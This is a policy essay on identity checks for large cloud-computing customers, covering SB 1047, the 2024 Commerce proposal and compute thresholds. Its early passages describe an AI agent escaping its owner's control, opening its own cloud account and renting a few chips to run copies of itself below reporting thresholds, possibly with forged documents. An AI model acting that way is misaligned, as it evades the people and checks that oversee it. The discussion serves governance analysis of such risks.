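AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now rent computers too. The technology news site InfoQ (2026) describes the risks of giving agents their owners' cloud credentials, and precautions such as blocking expensive machines and sending an alert when an agent starts a large one. In these cases the owner is still the customer, so a provider can check the owner as usual.

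An agent that escaped its owner's control and opened its own account would be a harder case. Egan and Heim compared such a system to a computer worm and wanted providers to verify that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) found that models could already start cloud machines and write code that spread itself, but had trouble passing identity checks. Models have improved a great deal since then, and AI can also help forge documents.

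A threshold designed for training would not catch such an agent. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fit in the memory of 13 chips with 80 billion bytes each. An agent could therefore rent enough chips to run a copy of itself while staying far below the thresholds of Egan and Heim or SB 1047. Catching it would require checks on small customers, which these schemes are designed to avoid.

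Proposals about AI agents try to connect each agent to someone legally responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents making economically significant transactions be required to register through a special kind of company, and that businesses check their credentials. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends asking, among other things, which legal person stands behind an agent and who can revoke its authority. Both deal with commerce in general, but a cloud provider could ask the same questions. Current financial rules offer little guidance because, as *SoK* (2026) points out, they assume that account holders are human.

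### The argument in outline

The case for universal checks on large customers rests on three premises:

1. A dangerous model is as dangerous whoever trains it.
2. Few customers rent enough computing to train one, so checking them all is cheap.
3. A rule for foreign customers encourages them to use American intermediaries.

If these are true, providers should check every large customer, American or foreign.

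### Does it matter who trains the model?

Suppose companies in Ohio and Shenzhen train identical models that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If thieves copy the weights, or either company publishes them, the public faces the same danger. SB 1047 reflected this reasoning by defining the harms it was meant to prevent, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, without mentioning the developer's nationality.

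But the Shenzhen company might work with China's military, which could use the model against American networks, while the Ohio company probably just wants to sell subscriptions. Officials with limited time have good reason to investigate adversaries first.

Intent matters much less for accidents, theft and models that evade human control, since all three can happen to well-meaning developers. Some Americans also have bad intentions, and a provider cannot recognize them by their citizenship. The first premise therefore holds for dangers that do not depend on the developer's aims, but not for military use or espionage. That is enough to justify identifying large American customers, but not treating them like foreign military contractors.

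### Are the checks really cheap?

Suppose 200 customers cross the threshold in a year and each check takes 40 hours. At the $118 an hour that Commerce assumed for a manager's time, the checks would cost $944,000, or $4,720 per customer. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, so a check would add less than a hundredth of 1 percent to the cost of such a run. Even if the check cost ten times as much, it would hardly matter to a customer that size.

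Identity checks have drawbacks besides expense. Directors might object to giving a cloud company their home addresses, and a laboratory might not want to describe its research to a provider that develops competing models. A university could lose time on a chip reservation while the provider checked its partners. Heim and colleagues warned that new requirements could also keep smaller companies out of the market and strengthen the largest providers.

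*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics considered know-your-customer rules for the cloud incompatible with privacy regulation, but the criticism it cites, from ITIF, concerned the much broader 2024 proposal. A threshold that limits checks to large customers exempts almost everyone whose privacy worried ITIF, including individuals who rent a single server. SB 1047 also allowed operators to ask corporate customers for company contact details instead of details identifying an individual. This protects employees' privacy but makes it harder to see who is behind a shell company.

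Checking every large customer also raises fears of government surveillance. A contributor to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that the checks would reveal who customers are, not the content of their work, and that banks already check their customers' identities. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because banks also report on what their customers do with their money. Keeping records with the provider unless there is a specific reason to report them, as Egan and Heim suggested, would be less intrusive than sending the government every large customer's details.

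Egan and Heim thought providers might already check their largest customers to make sure they would pay. If so, requiring these checks would add little cost but may also add little benefit. The benefit would come from checking the rare unknown customer and from having verified records if something goes wrong.

### A threshold that ages

The second premise holds only while the threshold is high, and officials face pressure to lower it as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A customer with 10,000 H100s could then train it in about 36 days without reaching even Egan and Heim's original threshold.

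Falling prices can have a similar effect. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H100s cost about $139 million. At $1.40, they cost about $97 million, so the same model would have fallen outside SB 1047.

All three plans would be revised over time. Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews by government and industry. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the bill's computing thresholds every year from 2027. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested convening experts to adjust the threshold whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computing.

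Officials can keep the threshold relevant by lowering it as training improves, but each time they do, providers have to check more customers. If officials instead leave it high to catch only the most advanced models, checks stay cheap, but customers can train models that match the most advanced ones of a few years earlier without being checked. Checking every large customer is therefore cheap for now, but its cost may rise if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger.

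### Hiding behind an American company

A foreign-only rule gives customers a reason to appear American. Someone could set up a Delaware company with a Californian owner and rent 60,000 H100s for a client abroad. Under the 2024 proposal, the identity check would end once the provider had established that the company and its owner were US persons. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would also ask where the money came from, what the chips were for and who else would use them.

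The Californian could lie when answering any of these questions. Egan and Heim hoped that a new Treasury register of company owners would help expose shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. A provider would now have to rely more on its own investigation or on government spot checks.

There is little public evidence that large foreign AI developers use American fronts. Reuters found out about Shenzhen University's indirect rental from Amazon only by reading Chinese procurement documents. This shows that an intermediary can go unnoticed, but not that many intermediaries are American. It is still plausible that foreign developers would use American fronts, because a rule covering only foreign customers would give them a new reason to. Checking every large customer would remove the advantage of claiming to be American,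 though it would not expose every front.

### American companies are already within reach

Officials could regulate large American developers directly instead of asking cloud companies to check them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for this, on the grounds that only a few companies carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. A 2026 Senate bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most advanced models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. American courts can punish a company in Ohio much more easily than one in Shenzhen. When the developer is foreign, the cloud provider may be the only party American officials can reach.

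This is a good reason to put the main duties on American developers themselves. But officials would still need another source to catch missing or false reports, so Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check large domestic customers too. They suggested that providers contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would limit the burden on companies that followed the rules.

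A provider's records are a useful check only if the provider is independent of the developer. If xAI verified its own identity before using its own data centers, nobody would learn anything. Egan and Heim left open whether their scheme should cover such companies. Heim and colleagues thought it should, but recognized that a developer and provider in the same company could agree to hide a training run. They saw a similar risk in close partnerships, such as Amazon's with Anthropic, and recommended whistleblower programs and outside inspections.

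Developers can also weaken the check by splitting a training run between providers. Heim and colleagues argued that if the threshold is slightly above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would need about ten times as much computing, and would have to use more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each one. A developer slightly above the threshold would need only two. Providers could catch this by sharing customer information, and they could compare two customer lists in ways that reveal only the names on both. But antitrust law may restrict such sharing, so the government would first have to clarify what the law allows.

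Identity checks on large American customers therefore make most sense as a supplement to developers' own reports. When a developer rents from an independent provider, the checks would help officials find a developer they didn't know about or catch a false report. For companies that own their clusters, officials would still need the companies' reports and some way to inspect the machines.

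## What the foreign limit shows about the purpose

A government might have any of three purposes for wanting to know who is using large amounts of computing power. Attribution means finding out who is behind an attack. Denial means keeping a capability from rivals. Oversight means knowing about dangerous AI training wherever it happens.

The 2024 proposal's limit to foreign customers is poor evidence that officials worried about hackers and China but not about dangerous models in general. None of these three concerns would lead to a rule that covers all foreigners and leaves out Americans. Other parts of the proposal are better evidence of what officials wanted.

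### What a rule for each purpose would contain

A rule designed to help investigators trace attacks to the people behind them would cover every account, however small, because one cheap server is enough to attack a hospital. It would cover Americans too, since hackers can pose as them. Providers would record whatever connects an account to a person, such as payment details and login addresses, and keep the records until investigators asked for them. Sending all the records to the government would achieve little, because almost none of the accounts would ever be involved in an attack. Investigators could use the records to trace the hacker, warn other victims and find related accounts. They would rarely need to know how much computing a customer used.

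A rule meant to deny rival countries AI computing would cover their companies, those companies' subsidiaries and anyone renting on their behalf, and would exempt allies. It would apply once a customer wanted enough chips, for training or for running finished models, to help a rival's AI industry or military. Before the rental began, a licensing office would need to know the customer's ultimate parent, the capacity and the intended use, and have the power to refuse. The 2026 remote-access rule has most of these features.

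A rule for oversight would cover anyone developing a sufficiently dangerous model, American or foreign, on rented machines or their own. It would exempt small accounts. Developers would report what the model could do, how they had tested it and how well they protected its weights. The reports would go to a technical agency able to judge them, early enough for it to ask for more tests, require safeguards or stop the training.

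### The 2024 proposal clause by clause

The table compares these predictions with the text that the Department of Commerce published.

| Part of the proposal | What it provides | Purpose it fits best | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause (§ 7.300) | Records to help with law enforcement requests, prevention of foreign cyberattacks, protection of national security | Attribution | "National security" could include all three purposes |
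| Customers covered (§§ 7.301 and 7.302) | Foreign customers from every country, and American companies with foreign beneficial owners | None | Attribution and oversight would include other Americans; denial would exempt allies |
| Size of account for identity checks (§ 7.301) | Any size, including free trials | Attribution | Nothing |
| Identity records (§ 7.302) | The provider keeps them for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it | Attribution | Nothing |
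| Compliance assessments (§ 7.305) | Commerce may recommend steps against the training of certain "foreign-owned" models | Denial | Allies' models are foreign-owned too |
| Special measures (§ 7.307) | Commerce may restrict or shut out foreign persons or countries | Denial | Commerce needs evidence of cyberattacks |
| Type of model reported (§ 7.301) | Large models, under a definition that includes evading human control | Oversight | The model must also be useful for cyberattacks |
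| Contents of the training report (§ 7.308) | Amount of computing, dates, type of chip, security of the weights, past breaches | Oversight | No safety test results |

The identity program closely fits the purpose of attribution, except that it leaves out Americans. Commerce also stated this purpose directly in its discussion of benefits, where it wrote that authorities struggle to trace and prevent attacks without effective attribution.

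Special measures are a form of denial, but they target hackers and those who supply them. They would also work slowly. Under the regulation, no provider would have to apply a measure until 180 days after Commerce issued its decision, although the preamble describes decisions as taking effect after 30 days. A hacker who rented a server for a weekend would have stopped using it by then, though the delay matters less for a reseller that has served hackers for years. Each measure would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

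The rules on compliance assessments come closer to denying AI capability. In deciding which providers to assess, Commerce would separately consider whether foreign hackers were likely to use a provider's services and whether a foreign person was likely to train a large model there. Even if no attack had occurred, it could then recommend measures against the risk that someone would use the service to train a "foreign-owned" model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider could decline the measures, but Commerce would count that against it in its next risk evaluation.

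Commerce could also respond to an assessment by reviewing the provider's transactions under its technology supply chain rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these rules let the Secretary prohibit transactions that pose certain risks. But Commerce uses the rules against technology from suppliers that foreign adversaries control, so it is unclear whether they could stop a Chinese company from renting American chips.

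The training report includes information useful for both denial and oversight. Officials looking for gaps in export controls would want to know the type of chip, because it would show whether a Chinese customer was renting hardware it could not buy. They would have less use for a description of how the customer protected its model weights, unless they feared that hackers or another government might steal them. Someone concerned about dangerous models would want that description whoever the customer was.

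The report's timing makes it poorly suited to denying customers access to computing. Suppose the provider's 15 days to report began when the customer's chips started running. At the training speed used earlier, a customer with 200,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 14 and a half days, before the report was due. Even if the 15 days began before the customer signed a contract, the provider could serve the customer without waiting for an answer from Commerce.

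The exemption for providers that police abuse applied to identity checks but not to training reports, which suggests that the reports had a separate purpose. If Commerce had wanted the reports only to deter ordinary hacking from rented servers, it could have accepted a good abuse program in place of both duties.

Some of the reasons Commerce gave for the cloud rules are weak evidence of its purpose. To justify regulation, it quoted a passage of the 2023 AI order on fraud, bias, displaced workers and reduced competition, then presented the rules as a response to "these threats." Verifying a foreign customer's identity does not protect anyone's job. The passage shows that officials connected the rules to a broad AI policy, but the duties they imposed are better evidence of what the rules were for.

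### What officials said in January 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo most clearly described the proposal as a way to deny access to computing power. On 26 January, three days before it appeared in the *Federal Register*, she told Reuters that she did not want "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" using American cloud services to train their models (*Eying China, US proposes 'know your customer' cloud computing requirements*). She explained that the United States was trying hard to deny China the computing power to train AI, and that this would do little good if Chinese companies could use American data centers instead.

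In the same interview, she gave a reason closer to oversight. She said cloud companies should have to know which of their biggest customers were training the biggest models, and that the government wanted to know too. How officials used the answers would depend "on what we find." They apparently wanted to see who was training large models before deciding how to act. The remark is also consistent with denial, because officials might have used the information to choose whom to cut off.

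Raimondo spoke at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution on the same day. According to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, she said, without naming any country, that cloud companies would have to report whenever a non-American customer trained a large language model. She also wanted to balance faster innovation with safety. Rozen and Hawkins (2024), in *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate*, quote her as calling it very dangerous for models to reach "non-state actors or people that aren't our allies." The proposal was broader, since it also covered customers from allied countries.

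At the Hoover event she also said that American developers would have to tell the government about each new large model and share "the safety data" for officials to review, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, an article on the news site Techstrong. *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Akin, likewise reports that companies would have to provide information on safety testing. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government wanted to know systems were safe before their release. He clearly described oversight as an aim, but he was talking about the developers' reports, not the cloud proposal.

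Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who led the Bureau of Industry and Security and signed the proposal, described a narrower aim. In the bureau's press release of 29 January, he said the proposal "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice" that the government would stop them from using American cloud services against American interests. He did not mention China or export controls. Elsewhere in the release, however, the bureau mentioned security risks from "frontier AI models" (the most advanced ones) as well as abuse of the cloud.

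Estevez's explanation is close to the legal text, while Raimondo's goes well beyond it. The law may account for some of the difference. In his message to Congress about the 2023 AI order, the president presented the rules on foreign cloud customers as a response to the emergency over cyberattacks and to "developments in associated technologies." Commerce had to connect the training report to that emergency whatever else officials hoped to achieve, so the proposal may overstate the importance of hacking.

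Raimondo was under no such constraint when she spoke to journalists, so her remarks may be better evidence of what she wanted. But she had political reasons to sound tough on China, and her remarks had no legal force. The proposal would not have let Commerce refuse a Chinese company simply for training a large model, which is what her remarks about denial seemed to require.

The two kinds of evidence are easier to reconcile if officials wanted to identify customers so that they could later deny access to some of them. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* explains why this might be useful. Commerce had thought a blanket ban on selling advanced chips to China was necessary because it was hard to find out who was using them there. But a cloud provider can distinguish between its customers and cut some of them off. With good identity records, officials could stop a missile laboratory from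 renting chips while allowing a video game studio to continue.

Commerce was also looking for ways to regulate the cloud through export controls at the time, according to the South China Morning Post. This makes it less likely that officials expected the 2024 proposal to deny access on its own. They may have wanted to learn how much computing power Chinese companies were renting before restricting it, but no official quoted here described such a plan.

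### How outside readers interpreted it

Allison and Triolo described three problems that correspond closely to attribution, denial and oversight, and traced each to a separate policy. Trump's 2021 order followed the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion, but work on the identity checks stalled early in the Biden administration after the industry objected. Work then resumed with a new focus on AI training, while the government was restricting chip sales to China and negotiating safety commitments with AI companies. Allison and Triolo thought reports on the largest models might also expose dangers unrelated to hacking, such as biological weapons.

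Their account explains why the proposal combines parts that fit different purposes. It also overstates the report's role in oversight. They wrote that the rules would show the government how developers were testing their models, but the proposal did not expressly require providers to report that.

Feldgoise and Dohmen were more cautious about attributing aims to the government. They thought Commerce had not explained what the training report was for, and they asked BIS to state the objective of "AI monitoring" more clearly so that companies and allied governments could understand it. ITIF doubted the whole proposal and complained that the administration had not shown why it was better than other policies.

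Others emphasized competition with China. The Federal Times opinion article *Know your customer as long as it's not China* (2024) assumes that Commerce designed the rule to keep valuable technology from countries such as China and Russia. It criticizes a loophole that would let some of the government's largest cloud suppliers keep pursuing profits in China. If the rule was meant to keep technology from those countries, the loophole was a serious mistake, but it could also mean that this was not the rule's main purpose.

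Rozen and Hawkins reported that the government could use the requirements to cut off an important way for Chinese companies to get computing power. Identity records collected to catch hackers could later help officials exclude Chinese developers, even if nobody planned that when drafting the rules.

### From the foreign limit to a conclusion about safety

The inference from the foreign limit can be set out as an argument, with "safety" meaning the prevention of harm from dangerous models, including accidents and loss of control:

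1. A rule's scope is evidence of its purpose.
2. The scope was foreign only.
3. A government with a safety purpose would not stop at nationality.
4. Therefore, the purpose was not safety.

The foreign-only limit is good evidence of the rules' purpose only if officials were free to choose it. The strongest objection to using it as evidence is that they may not have been, since IEEPA gave the president little power over business between Americans. If officials could regulate only foreign transactions, they would have written a foreign-only rule whether they were concerned about safety, hackers or China.

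The foreign limit is weaker evidence of purpose if the law may have left officials no choice, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that officials who were free to choose would write a foreign-only rule 20 percent of the time if their purpose was safety and 80 percent of the time if it was something else. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing such a rule, be 80 percent confident that the purpose was not safety. But if there is also a 75 percent chance that the law required a foreign-only rule, one would appear 80 percent of the time under a safety purpose and 95 percent of the time under another. The same person should then be only about 54 percent confident.

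The objection is weaker for the training report, because Biden could have tried to extend it to American customers under the Defense Production Act. Still, the choices the law clearly left open are better evidence of the purpose than the foreign limit. Biden could have limited the report to customers from rival countries but covered all foreigners, which counts against denial as the only purpose. Commerce could have asked for safety test results and did not, which counts against oversight. Its questions about the security of model weights count in favor of oversight, though less strongly, because stolen weights could also help hackers.

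The cloud rules covered only foreign customers, but the 2023 AI order as a whole was broader. Biden required reports from American developers in the same section of the order, and Raimondo discussed both sets of reports at the same event. A year after the order, a White House fact sheet listed foreign actors' efforts to develop harmful AI among a broad range of "safety and security risks" and placed the American developers' reports under the same heading. The administration evidently regarded the domestic and foreign measures as parts of one policy.

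Someone defending the inference could reply that the two parts were unequal, because American developers had to report their safety test results but providers did not have to report those of foreign customers. Cloud providers don't normally have those results, which could explain the difference, but they don't normally know about customers' past security breaches either, and Commerce wanted those reported. The difference is therefore some evidence that officials wanted the foreign reports more for security than for safety. It does not show that they were unconcerned about safety in general, since they asked American developers about it directly.

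The domestic reports are also not evidence of Trump's aims in 2021, since his order had no domestic counterpart and did not cover large training runs. The order's text supports reading its purpose as identifying hackers and denying them service, so there is no need to infer that purpose from the foreign limit.

The claim that a safety rule would not stop at nationality is right about accidents and loss of control, which are as serious whoever trains the model. It is only partly right about misuse, because misuse depends on who has the model, and American officials have fewer ways to question a developer abroad. These are reasons to pay more attention to some foreign customers, but they do not justify a proposal that would have covered a British university and exempted a hostile American. A government concerned about misuse would look for signs of bad intent or ties to hostile groups, and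 nationality is a crude substitute for either.

Even if all the premises were true, they would not rule out safety as a purpose. A rule can have several purposes, and officials may accept one that serves some of them badly because they can't get a better one. The same argument would also rule out attribution, since hackers can pose as Americans and an attribution rule would need to cover American customers too. But Commerce named law enforcement requests in the purpose clause and built the identity program around them. If officials could pursue attribution through a foreign-only rule that served it imperfectly, they could have pursued safety the same way.
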